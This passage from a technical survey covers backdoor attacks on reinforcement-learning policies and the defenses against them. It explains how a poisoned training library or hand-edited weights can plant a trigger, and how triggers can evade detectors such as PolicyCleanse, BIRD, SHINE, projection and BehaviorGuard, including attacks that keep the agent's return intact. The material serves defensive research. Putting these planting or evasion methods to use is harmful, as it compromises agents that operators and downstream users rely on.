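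*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks that reach the victim through downloaded software or models. The first, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores recent experience until the policy learns from it. Developers usually take this code from a public library and rarely read it. The malicious version detects a white trigger in the corner of the image and alters the observations and rewards that pass through the buffer.

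Retraining from scratch with the same library doesn't remove this backdoor, because the buffer plants it again. Vyas and colleagues say the attack needs much less access than earlier ones. It does need less access to install, since nobody has to break into the developer's computer, but the installed buffer can read and change the same data as an intruder on the training machine.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. The attacker chooses one neuron in the first layer to act as a switch and sets its weights to zero everywhere except in the trigger area. The trigger uses the brightest value for each pixel with a positive weight and the darkest for each pixel with a negative one. The attacker adjusts the bias so that the neuron activates only when the trigger is present.

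Suppose the trigger covers three pixels, which a neuron weights by 10, −10 and 10, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The pattern that activates the neuron most is 1, 0, 1, which gives a weighted sum of 20. With a bias of −19.9, the neuron outputs 0.1. If the first pixel is 0.98, the sum including the bias is −0.1 and the neuron outputs 0. The attacker then picks one neuron in each later layer to amplify this signal, until it raises the target action and suppresses all others.

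When the switch is off, the edited policy behaves like the original with a few neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return this loses, but only for a network with one hidden layer. They compared both attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL on six Atari games. The first four numeric columns show attack success, and the last shows the InfrectroRL agent's normal return as a share of a clean agent's.

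| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL | InfrectroRL, normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% | 100% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% | 89.9% | 29.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 32.9% | 49.8% | 31.3% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% | 99.8% | 23.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |

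InfrectroRL's near-perfect results make sense, because the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the policy's weights instead of relying on the agent to learn it. The edited policies also got past two defenses designed for reinforcement learning. TrojanentRL performs about as well as TrojDRL, but in three of the games that means a success rate of around 30% or less.

Here, TrojDRL succeeded only 26.9% of the time on Breakout, but even a weakened version reached 99.8% in Rathbun and colleagues' tests. How researchers train the agents and measure success can evidently affect the results more than the choice of attack.

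### What each attacker must control

The table below lists the main attacks on policies, including those from earlier sections. The results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | The moves of a practice opponent | An opponent idle for four steps | Boxing, LSTM with PPO | 91% attack success |
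| BAFFLE | 10% of a dataset | Three velocity readings at their medians | Hopper, nine algorithms | Return down 63% on average |
| CS-GBA | 5% of a dataset | One reading at its 95th percentile | Walker2D, CQL | Return down from 3,430 to 452 |
| Daze | The simulator, but not the rewards | An extra number in the observation | Hopper | 94% attack success |
| LavaWorld backdoor | The environment and its rewards | Lava in a T or cross shape | LavaWorld | 94 of 100 triggered episodes |
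| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during training | A 3 × 3 patch of pixels | Six Atari games | 99% to 100% attack success in the original tests |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards in finished episodes | A fixed pattern in the observation | Six environments | 100% attack success with unbounded rewards |
| Q-Incept | Observations, actions and rewards in finished episodes | A fixed pattern in the observation | Seven environments | 62% to 100% attack success with bounded rewards |
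| TrojanentRL | A library used in training | White pixels in a corner | Six Atari games | 23% to 100% attack success |
| DGBA | The training code and camera images | A printed patch on the floor | Physical TurtleBot3 | 83.5% attack success |
| BACKDOORL | The whole training process | An opponent standing still | Four two-player games | Win rate down 17 to 37 points |
| InfrectroRL | The finished weights | A calculated pixel pattern | Six Atari games | 99% to 100% attack success |

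## Can a backdoor be found in a trained policy and removed?

To find a backdoor in a downloaded policy, a developer has to activate it without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for classifiers, and researchers have developed four comparable methods for policies. All four look for something that makes the agent's return drop sharply, so they can miss a backdoor that doesn't reduce the return.

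### Why trigger inversion doesn't carry over directly

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that produces each possible output, but many policies have no list of outputs to go through. For example, the humanoid robots in BACKDOORL's games choose 17 continuous motor values at every step. In games with only a few possible actions, a defender can treat each action as a class. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with Neural Cleanse and a newer classifier method on four Atari games and SMAC, and neither reliably told backdoored policies from clean ones. The Atari triggers made the agent act at random, so there was no target action to find.

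In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on agents that did have a target action. On three Atari games, the patches Neural Cleanse recovered scored only 0.22 to 0.30 for similarity to the real patch, where 1 is a perfect match. A small patch is probably weaker evidence of a backdoor in a game than in a photograph. The ball in Pong is only a few pixels, so a small change to the screen can legitimately change what a clean agent does.

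A policy's mistakes can also take time to show. A classifier gives the wrong label immediately, but a robot that has started to fail may stay upright for a while. In agents trained with BACKDOORL's method, the drop in return was hard to see at the first step and became clear only after about 40 steps.

The trigger may also be a sequence of moves of unknown length. Ten moves by a humanoid opponent consist of 170 numbers, and 40 moves by a four-legged "ant" robot, with eight motor values per move, consist of 320. The defender can't insert these numbers into the agent's observation, because the agent sees the opponent's moves only through their effects in the game.

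### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem. They train a new opponent whose goal is to make the suspect agent fail. The defender needs a copy of the game and the suspect agent's rewards, but not its weights until the repair. Training repeats these steps:

1. The opponent makes $N$ moves, 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids.
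2. It stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards.
3. It receives a final reward of +1,000 if the agent's return collapsed during those 50 steps, and −1,000 if it didn't.
4. PPO updates the opponent. The suspect agent doesn't change.

The opponent therefore maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N R_{\text{end}},$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$ and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the final reward of ±1,000. The waiting period helps to separate a backdoor from an ordinary defeat. A clean agent should recover when its opponent stops moving, whereas a BACKDOORL agent keeps failing.

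For humanoids, a collapse means that the robot falls over, while for ants it means an unusually low return. The defender first runs the agent against an idle opponent 500 times, then computes the median return and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. A return counts as a collapse if it is about 5.9 MADs or more below the median. With a median of 50 and a MAD of 10, the threshold is about −9.

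Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. They built the backdoors as in BACKDOORL, but gave each agent its own random trigger moves and made some agents freeze or move at random instead of failing quickly. A trigger may work only from some starting positions, so the defender trains several opponents with different random seeds and flags the agent if any of them succeeds. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of seeds produced a working trigger for backdoored ants and at least 36.6% for backdoored humanoids, and no seed produced one for a clean agent. With many seeds combined, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly.

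The two percentages are lower bounds for a single attempt. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 25 independent attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In a separate test, three seeds were enough to detect all 50 agents, which would be very unlikely at 11.6% per attempt. The lower bounds probably come from the agents that froze or moved at random, since Guo and colleagues found those agents' triggers less often.

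The moves that PolicyCleanse finds often differ from the attacker's but have the same effect. To repair the agent, the defender takes recordings of it failing and replaces each bad action with the one that leads to the highest return from that point. The defender then trains the agent to imitate both the corrected recordings and normal ones. This worked better than the fine-tuning defense that Wang, Javed and colleagues had tried on BACKDOORL, though in some games the win rate was only about 3% higher.

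### Searching move by move

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, don't train an opponent. They search the possible sequences directly with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The defender needs a simulator and has to be able to query the agent, but never needs its weights. The search looks for the opponent's moves $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that maximise

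$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward. It builds a tree in which each branch is a possible move:

1. The search follows the existing branches to a position it hasn't fully explored.
2. It adds a new move there, either completely at random or from the region around the best move tried so far.
3. It simulates the rest of the sequence and records the agent's rewards.
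4. It passes the result back up the tree, so that each move's score reflects the worst outcome for the agent found after it.

The defender then replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure. For ants and humanoids, the criteria for a working trigger are much the same as in PolicyCleanse. A third test uses a simulated mobile network, in which the policy assigns phones to base stations and the attacker controls one phone. In this test, a trigger works if it cuts off another user's connection. The table gives the share of seeds for which the search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

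| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ant) | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Network, backdoor activates easily | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, activates moderately often | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, activates rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse at finding the ant triggers, so many of them can be found without a trained or planned search. The humanoid and network results are better evidence for planning. In the humanoid game, Plan2Cleanse averaged 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

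Plan2Cleanse leaves the policy unchanged. While the agent is running, it compares the opponent's moves with the triggers found earlier. If a move is close to one of them, it simulates alternative actions a few steps ahead and uses the best one. The simulation takes about 2,000 steps per decision for a humanoid and about 26 milliseconds in the mobile network, where looking one step ahead is enough.

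In the humanoid game, planning raised the backdoored agent's win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after PolicyCleanse's repair. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from looking ahead, which could help any agent. For ants, PolicyCleanse's repair did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for planning. Planning also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so any trigger that the search missed still works.

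### Using the agent's own value estimates

BIRD requires more access. The defender needs a clean environment, the policy's weights and its value network, which many training algorithms produce alongside the policy. If the attacker gave the agent large rewards for obeying the trigger, the value network should still predict a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that maximises

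$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)\right],$$

the return that the agent expects from the actions it would take after the change. Two further terms favour small, solid patches, because most known triggers look like that. The search uses the value network only to score each attempt and doesn't follow its gradients, which might lead to a pattern that fools the value network without affecting the policy.

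The defender then adds the recovered patch to every observation in the clean environment and measures the actual return. A clean agent's value network learned from honest rewards, so a patch that raises its estimates should help the agent or do nothing. In a backdoored agent, the predicted return is high but the actual return collapses. BIRD computes

$$\phi = \frac{\text{return with the patch} - \text{return without it}}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}$$

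and flags the policy if $\phi \le -0.9$. If returns run from 0 to 100, a fall from 95 to 3 gives −0.92 and a fall from 95 to 30 gives −0.65, so only the first is flagged.

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested ten policies in each environment, five of them backdoored. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoored policies found with the share of flagged policies that had a backdoor. BIRD scored 0.909 on Q\*bert and 1.0 in one version of SMAC, but only 0.667 on You Shall Not Pass, the same as a detector that flags all ten policies. When they instead judged the same recovered triggers by size, as Neural Cleanse does, the scores were 0.571, 0.347 and 0.263, respectively.

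Removing the backdoor is harder than finding it. The recovered patch is rarely identical to the real trigger, so retraining the agent to ignore the recovered patch can leave the real trigger working. Because the two patches tend to activate many of the same neurons, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered patch. It then retrains the agent with that patch present, using unpoisoned rewards and a constraint that keeps the agent's behaviour in clean states close to what it was before. In SMAC, with agents trained by COMA (one of two team algorithms tested), the win rate under the real trigger was 90.7% after this repair and 6.7% after retraining without the reset.

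| Environment | No trigger, before repair | Trigger, before repair | No trigger, after repair | Trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 320 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 529 | 543 |
| Q\*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 13,389 | 12,694 |
| SMAC (QMIX) | 74.4% | 6.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| SMAC (COMA) | 93.0% | 1.3% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% |

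The Atari figures are scores and the others are win rates. Ordinary fine-tuning in the clean environment barely weakened the backdoor, raising the Breakout score under the trigger only from 8 to 11. Chen, Guo and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that keeps the policy's weights small, so that the backdoor can't depend on a few very active neurons. Against this attack on Space Invaders, BIRD still raised the score under the trigger from 170 to 512.

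BIRD's search depends on a value network that has learned the false rewards, but a supplier could ship a clean value network with a backdoored policy. The search may also fail against SleeperNets, which in theory caps the value of triggered states at 1, and that might be too low to lead the search to the trigger. BIRD still worked on Pong agents that Chen, Chin and colleagues had backdoored with SleeperNets, raising the score under the trigger from 0.03 to 0.96 out of 1. However, a point in Pong is worth only 1, so a value of 1 is still high there, and a game with larger rewards would be a harder test. Later tests found attacks that BIRD fails to stop.

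### Working backwards from failures

SHINE is meant for a defender who has no clean environment and whose agent has already started to fail. Yuan and colleagues argue that a clean simulator of real traffic, for example, is beyond most users' means, and that an attacker could get access to it anyway. Their method starts from recordings of the agent in an environment where the trigger sometimes appears:

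1. The defender trains a model to predict how each episode ends, and uses it to pick out the steps that contributed most to the failures.
2. In those steps, the defender hides as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. Whatever has to stay visible is the suspected trigger.
3. The defender retrains the agent in the same environment.

The second step is to search for a mask $m$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t \odot m)]$, the expected log-probability of the original action when the agent sees only the unmasked part of the state, with a penalty for each part left visible. If a Pong agent moves its paddle because of a patch in the corner, its action will change when the patch is hidden but not when the ball is.

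If a suspected trigger covers too much of the observation, such as more than 5%, SHINE discards it. Otherwise it retrains the agent, without deciding whether the policy has a backdoor. The procedure did little harm to clean agents. On Pong, where scores run from −1 to 1, a clean agent's score fell from 0.778 to 0.769.

The retraining maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\left[\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid \hat s)\, A_\pi(\hat s, a)\right],$$

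where $\hat\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat s$ is a state in the poisoned environment, and $A_\pi$ is the advantage of an action under the old policy. Two constraints limit how far the new policy's action probabilities may move on average, one across all states and the other across clean states only.

Yuan and colleagues derive two guarantees from this. In the poisoned environment, the new policy's return is at least as high as the old policy's. In the clean environment, the return changes by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any clean state.

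The first guarantee comes from the theory behind TRPO. It assumes that retraining maximises the expected gain minus a penalty for the largest change to the policy in any state. SHINE limits the average change instead and estimates the gain from samples, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover SHINE's algorithm. The guarantee can also be met with no improvement, and it would hold for retraining without a recovered trigger. In practice, retraining removes a backdoor only if the trigger appears during retraining and responding to it lowers the agent's reward, because otherwise retraining doesn't discourage that response.

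The second guarantee assumes that the defender can tell clean states from triggered ones. SHINE does this by comparing each state with the recovered trigger, so an error in that trigger can put the constraint on the wrong states. This part of the method seems to matter most. On Pong, plain retraining in the poisoned environment raised the backdoored agent's score there only from −0.01 to 0.03, and cut its score in the clean environment from 0.68 to 0.29. SHINE raised both scores to 0.73, and it still worked on Pong with only 20 failed episodes to learn from. On You Shall Not Pass, it raised the win rate in the poisoned environment from 17.9% to 48.2%.

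Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's improvements on Atari, even with the official code and advice from its first author. SHINE's reported results therefore deserve more caution than BIRD's, which they reproduced at least in part.

### Backdoors that leave the return intact

All four methods assume that an activated backdoor lowers the agent's return. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse search for a low return, BIRD uses a low return to confirm the trigger, and SHINE starts from episodes that ended badly. Yuan and colleagues make the assumption explicit by calling an attack that doesn't significantly reduce total reward "unsuccessful and not that valuable for defending".

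Many attackers wouldn't agree. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* defines success as getting the agent to take the target action in triggered states, whatever that does to its return. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, give the attacker a separate reward function $r_1$ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_1(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

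when the trigger is active. The attacker works directly against the victim only in the special case where $r_1 = -r$, the negative of the victim's own reward. In other cases, the attacker's gain may cost the victim very little.

Suppose a trading agent normally earns 100, and a trigger makes it buy from the attacker at a slightly inflated price, which reduces its return to 98. On a scale from 0 to 100, BIRD's $\phi$ would be −0.02, far from −0.9. PolicyCleanse would treat the loss as normal variation, and SHINE would have no failed episode to explain. *BehaviorGuard* also objects to these three methods because rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

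BIRD shows the patch at every step, which can help when a backdoor does no damage if triggered only briefly. In Breakout, for example, an agent can stand still for a moment without harm, but it loses the game if it never moves. Showing the patch at every step doesn't help if the reward function leaves out the harm. If a delivery robot's reward covers only speed and collisions, a trigger that sends it past the attacker's camera on an equally fast route has no effect on its return.

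Chen, Chin and colleagues reply that a defender can replace the return with any rule that describes an unwanted outcome, as they did with falls and lost connections. This makes Plan2Cleanse more flexible than a method tied to the original rewards, but the defender must anticipate the harm. Their tests with noisy rewards and with rewards only at the end of a game don't address the problem, because the backdoored agents in those tests still failed.

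Guo and colleagues tested a related weakness in PolicyCleanse. Their adaptive attacker trains the backdoored agent to fail slowly, so that its return doesn't collapse within the 50 steps that PolicyCleanse observes. The attacker runs PolicyCleanse on each version of the agent, makes the failure milder if PolicyCleanse finds a trigger and more severe if it doesn't, and settles on a version after 10 to 13 rounds. The resulting agents escaped detection in all four games.

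They were also much less useful to the attacker. The attack's effectiveness fell by more than 19.6% in all four games, and in three of them the triggered agent failed hardly more often than a clean one. Failures took 14% to 59% longer to occur, which would give a human operator more time to notice and take over. Guo and colleagues therefore think an attacker would have little incentive to use this version, though they list adaptive attacks as a limitation and accept that better ones may exist.

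Their reply is convincing when the attacker wants the agent to lose quickly, as BACKDOORL was built to make it do. An attacker who wants one particular action doesn't need the agent to fail, and so might be able to hide from PolicyCleanse without weakening the attack.

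## Can a backdoor be blocked while the agent runs?

A developer who can't find or remove a backdoor can still try to stop it from taking effect. Without changing the policy, a separate program either cleans each observation before the policy receives it or raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Most of these programs don't depend on rewards, so in principle they could catch a backdoor that doesn't lower the return. However, they need clean data recorded during normal operation.

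### Projecting away the trigger

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed cleaning the observations. An observation is a list of $D$ numbers, such as pixel values. Clean observations don't fill the whole $D$-dimensional space, because many of the numbers vary together or never vary at all. The method assumes that the trigger lies in directions that clean observations hardly use, and removes those directions:

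1. The defender runs the policy in a clean environment and collects $n$ observations.
2. A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which these observations vary most. The defender keeps the top $d$ directions, which span the "safe subspace" $E$.
3. While the agent runs, the defender replaces each observation with the nearest point in $E$ and passes that to the policy.

The defender never retrains the policy or looks at its weights.

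Suppose a car's policy observes three numbers: two speedometer readings, which always agree, and the distance to the next car. Clean observations have the form $(a, a, b)$, so $E$ is a plane, and projecting onto it replaces both speeds with their average. Take the clean observation $(4, 4, 7)$ and three possible triggers:

- Adding $(1, -1, 0)$ gives $(5, 3, 7)$. Projection turns this back into $(4, 4, 7)$, so the trigger is gone.
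- Adding $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(5, 5, 7)$. This is already in the plane, so projection changes nothing and the trigger survives.
- Adding $(2, 0, 0)$ gives $(6, 4, 7)$. Projection turns this into $(5, 5, 7)$, which removes part of the trigger and leaves the rest.

The method's guarantee covers only the first case, where the trigger is at right angles to $E$. It also assumes that the backdoored policy acts optimally on clean observations and that its output changes gradually as the observation changes, at a rate of at most $L$. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, write the guarantee as

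$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \epsilon,$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible return, $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the return of the policy with projection while the attacker shows the trigger, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean observations along the $i$-th direction. The first term is the cost of discarding some legitimate information. The second is the error from estimating $E$ with limited data. Bharti and colleagues prove that the number of clean interactions needed is

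$$O\left(\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The version in *ORAN-DEFEND* also divides by the square of the gap between $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_{d+1}$, so the defender needs far more data if the variance falls off gradually, with no clear cutoff.

The bound requires a very large number of observations for Atari. An agent that sees four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels has $D = 28{,}224$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, $(1-\gamma)^4$ is $10^{-8}$. If no reward exceeds 1, the largest possible return is 100, and keeping the error below 1 takes about 2.8 trillion observations, ignoring constants. Atari experiments with this method have used tens of thousands. Bharti and colleagues report that it performs well on two Atari games, but the bound doesn't explain that success.

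### Triggers that survive projection

Uddin and colleagues applied projection to mobile networks, where operators buy trained control policies from outside vendors. Each observation contained eight measurements, such as bitrate and signal strength, over 20 time steps, so $D = 160$. The policy could either maintain service quality or degrade it, and degrading it was the target action. They adapted four attacks to this task. For the defense, they kept 20 directions, estimated from 2,048 clean observations.

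In the first test, they removed any part of each trigger that lay inside $E$, which guaranteed that the assumption held. Projection restored all of the lost return for all four attacks. The test was also easy because maintaining quality was always the right action. A projection that erased most of the useful information might have scored just as well if the policy then maintained quality by default.

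In the second test, the triggers changed the same measurements that the policy relies on. Uddin and colleagues measured how much of each trigger lay outside $E$ by dividing the length of the outside part by the length of the whole trigger. For the three speedometer triggers above, this fraction is 1, 0 and 0.71. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, trained only on clean observations.

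| Attack | Fraction of trigger outside $E$ | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The parts inside and outside $E$ are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. The SleeperNets trigger, with a fraction of 67.4%, kept about 74% of its length after projection, and the attack kept most of its effect. The autoencoder did much better, probably because it learns which combinations of measurements are normal and not just which directions. But it has no guarantee, and a trigger that is itself a normal combination might get through.

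The length of the part that projection removes can also be used to detect triggered observations. Uddin and colleagues evaluated this detector by its AUC, the probability that a random triggered observation scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was at least 0.98 in the first test, but in the second it was only 0.52 to 0.62 for the three attacks that projection failed to stop.

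In-distribution triggers cause the same problem in games. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis trained a Breakout agent with a backdoor triggered by a missing tile in the wall of bricks. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, but the game's rules never produce this particular gap. They estimated $E$ from 32,768 clean observations. Projection fully restored the agent's score when the trigger was a white square in the corner, but did nothing against the missing tile. Keeping more or fewer directions barely helped. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

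### Watching the policy's neurons

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis suggested looking inside the policy instead. A trigger may look normal on the screen and still produce unusual activity in the network. They tested this in LavaWorld, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. The detector works like this:

1. The defender runs the agent for 10,000 clean episodes and records how strongly each of 64 neurons activates.
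2. For each neuron, the defender notes the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. The defender flags an episode if too many activations fall outside their normal ranges.

The detection method caught 92% of the episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it. It takes very little compute, but the defender needs access to the network's internal values.

These figures are probably optimistic. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tried nine sets of percentile ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the figures for the best set. A real defender can't choose the settings this way because they have no triggered episodes. The experiment also covers only one trigger in one small game. The backdoored agent walks into lava, which it rarely does otherwise, so some of the unusual activity may come from the last steps before failure, when an alarm is of little use.

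### Watching the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard needs only the policy's output. Yu, Yin and colleagues, who describe it in *BehaviorGuard*, first record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$ during clean runs. When the agent is in use, they measure how many standard deviations each probability lies from its mean. If the policy gives action $k$ a probability of $p_k$, this distance is $z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$, with a tiny constant added to $\sigma_k$ to prevent division by zero. The drift score of a step is half the sum of the squared distances,

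$$\tfrac12\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. Suppose a car can brake or drive on, and normally brakes with a probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probability of braking rises to 0.12, the score is 0.16. If a trigger raises it to 0.90, the score is 256.

The defender judges a whole episode by combining its average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. The threshold is the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean episodes cause a false alarm.

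The defender can also correct actions during the episode. If five steps in a row score above the 95th percentile for clean runs, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action half the time, as long as the high scores continue. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs, regardless of the current state. This may work in a game that unfolds much the same way each time, but it would be dangerous on a road, where the right action at second 40 depends on the traffic.

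Yu, Yin and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with seven other defenses: BIRD, SHINE, projection, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, plain retraining, and FeatureRE, another trigger inversion method. They tested the defenses against TrojDRL on Atari games, BACKDOORL on two-player games and MARNet on cooperative teams. The table shows some of the results with the trigger present, as scores for Atari and win rates for the rest. A dash means they report no result.

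| Defense | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong | You Shall Not Pass | Run to Goal (ant) | Team (COMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no trigger | 445 | 722 | 16.9 | 48.7% | 49.9% | 95.1% |
| None | 33 | 114 | 2.1 | 18.3% | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Retraining | 309 | 752 | 3.0 | 27.7% | 37.4% | 82.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 23 | 397 | 0.1 | – | – | 21.6% |
| FeatureRE | 31 | 510 | 4.9 | – | – | 24.7% |
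| STRIP | 445 | 796 | 15.6 | – | – | 71.3% |
| Projection | 221 | 429 | – | – | – | – |
| BIRD | 404 | 653 | – | 43.6% | 42.4% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 571 | 952 | 17.9 | 47.2% | 45.2% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 783 | 18.2 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 94.2% |

SHINE did better on Breakout and Space Invaders, but BehaviorGuard was more consistent across types of game and much faster. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes, including calibration on 1,000 clean episodes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for projection and 6.8 hours for SHINE. Projection also cut the agent's Breakout score from 445 to 212 when there was no trigger. It may have had too little data, since Yu, Yin and colleagues calibrated it on only ten episodes in the timing test.

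BehaviorGuard's advantage was larger against newer attacks. When the attacker kept the false rewards within normal bounds, as Q-Incept does, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance, while BIRD recovered 64% and SHINE 72%. When the trigger was a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen over four steps, BehaviorGuard recovered 98%, BIRD 74% and SHINE 88%.

On Atari, the detector's AUC was above 0.90. In three two-player games, it caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector needed an extra measure of how abruptly the scores change in those games, because the drift score and its rare values alone caught only about half. The formula requires a list of actions, but the agents in these games choose continuous motor values. Yu, Yin and colleagues list continuous actions as future work, so it's unclear exactly what the scores measured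 in these games.

### Does a backdoor leave traces without the trigger?

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues also argue that a backdoored policy has to shift its action probabilities even when no trigger is present, because otherwise the backdoor wouldn't activate reliably. If they are right, a developer could recognise a backdoored policy before anyone uses the trigger.

The evidence is a comparison of drift scores from clean and backdoored policies. Scores were more spread out than those of clean policies when TrojDRL was used in Breakout, but more concentrated when BACKDOORL was used in Sumo, so a defender wouldn't know in advance which change to look for. The detection rates for the two-player games don't test the claim either, because they come from comparing triggered episodes with clean ones.

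A backdoor can change how an agent behaves in normal states, even though the theorems behind SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze show that the attack leaves the optimal policy in those states unchanged. One reason is that real training falls short of the optimal policy, so learning the backdoor can still disturb normal behaviour. Another is that two policies can earn the same return with different action probabilities. If two routes to a goal are equally long, a clean policy might go left half of the time and a backdoored one 80% of the time.

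A backdoor doesn't have to leave a trace. A supplier could ship a clean policy with a short program that takes over when it detects the trigger. Until then, the action probabilities are exactly those of the clean policy. InfrectroRL, which edits a few neurons in a finished policy, should also leave very little to find in many games. Many backdoors that attackers plant through training may still leave a trace, however.

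Such traces would also be difficult to use in practice. Honest policies trained with different random seeds differ from one another, and the traces would have to be larger than those differences. The defender also needs a suitable baseline. If the clean statistics come from the suspect policy's own runs, they already include any trace, so it won't appear as drift. If they come from an honest policy for the same task, the developer could use that policy instead.

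### Measuring how unfamiliar a step is

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) assumes that the defender sees only the agent's observations and actions. Its detector uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. The variance is low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for unfamiliar ones.

1. The defender records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment, each up to 200 steps long.
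2. The defender trains a recurrent network and a Gaussian process together to predict each episode's final reward from its observations and actions.
3. When the agent is in use, the defender takes the episode so far and completes it with the endings of recorded clean episodes, because the model expects full episodes.
4. The defender computes the variance at the current step for each completed version, averages the middle half of the values, and raises an alarm if the result is high.

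With a single reference point and one term left out, the variance is $1 - k^2$, where $k = e^{-r^2/2}$ and $r$ is the distance between the current step and the reference point in the network's internal representation. The variance rises from 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.98 at a distance of 2.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. Their proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is most of the conclusion. An in-distribution trigger that leads to an ordinary-looking action could violate that assumption.

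Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against TrojDRL on three Atari games and against BACKDOORL on four two-player games, using only the first four steps after each trigger. Agents usually need at least seven bad steps to fail, so an alarm within four can still help. PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 on Atari and 0.859 on the two-player games. STRIP scored higher on Atari (0.900) but needs the policy's action probabilities. When Guo and Huang replaced the learned backdoor with a hard-coded program that takes over when it detects the trigger, STRIP's AUC fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard's was 0.868 on Atari and 0.878 on the two-player games.

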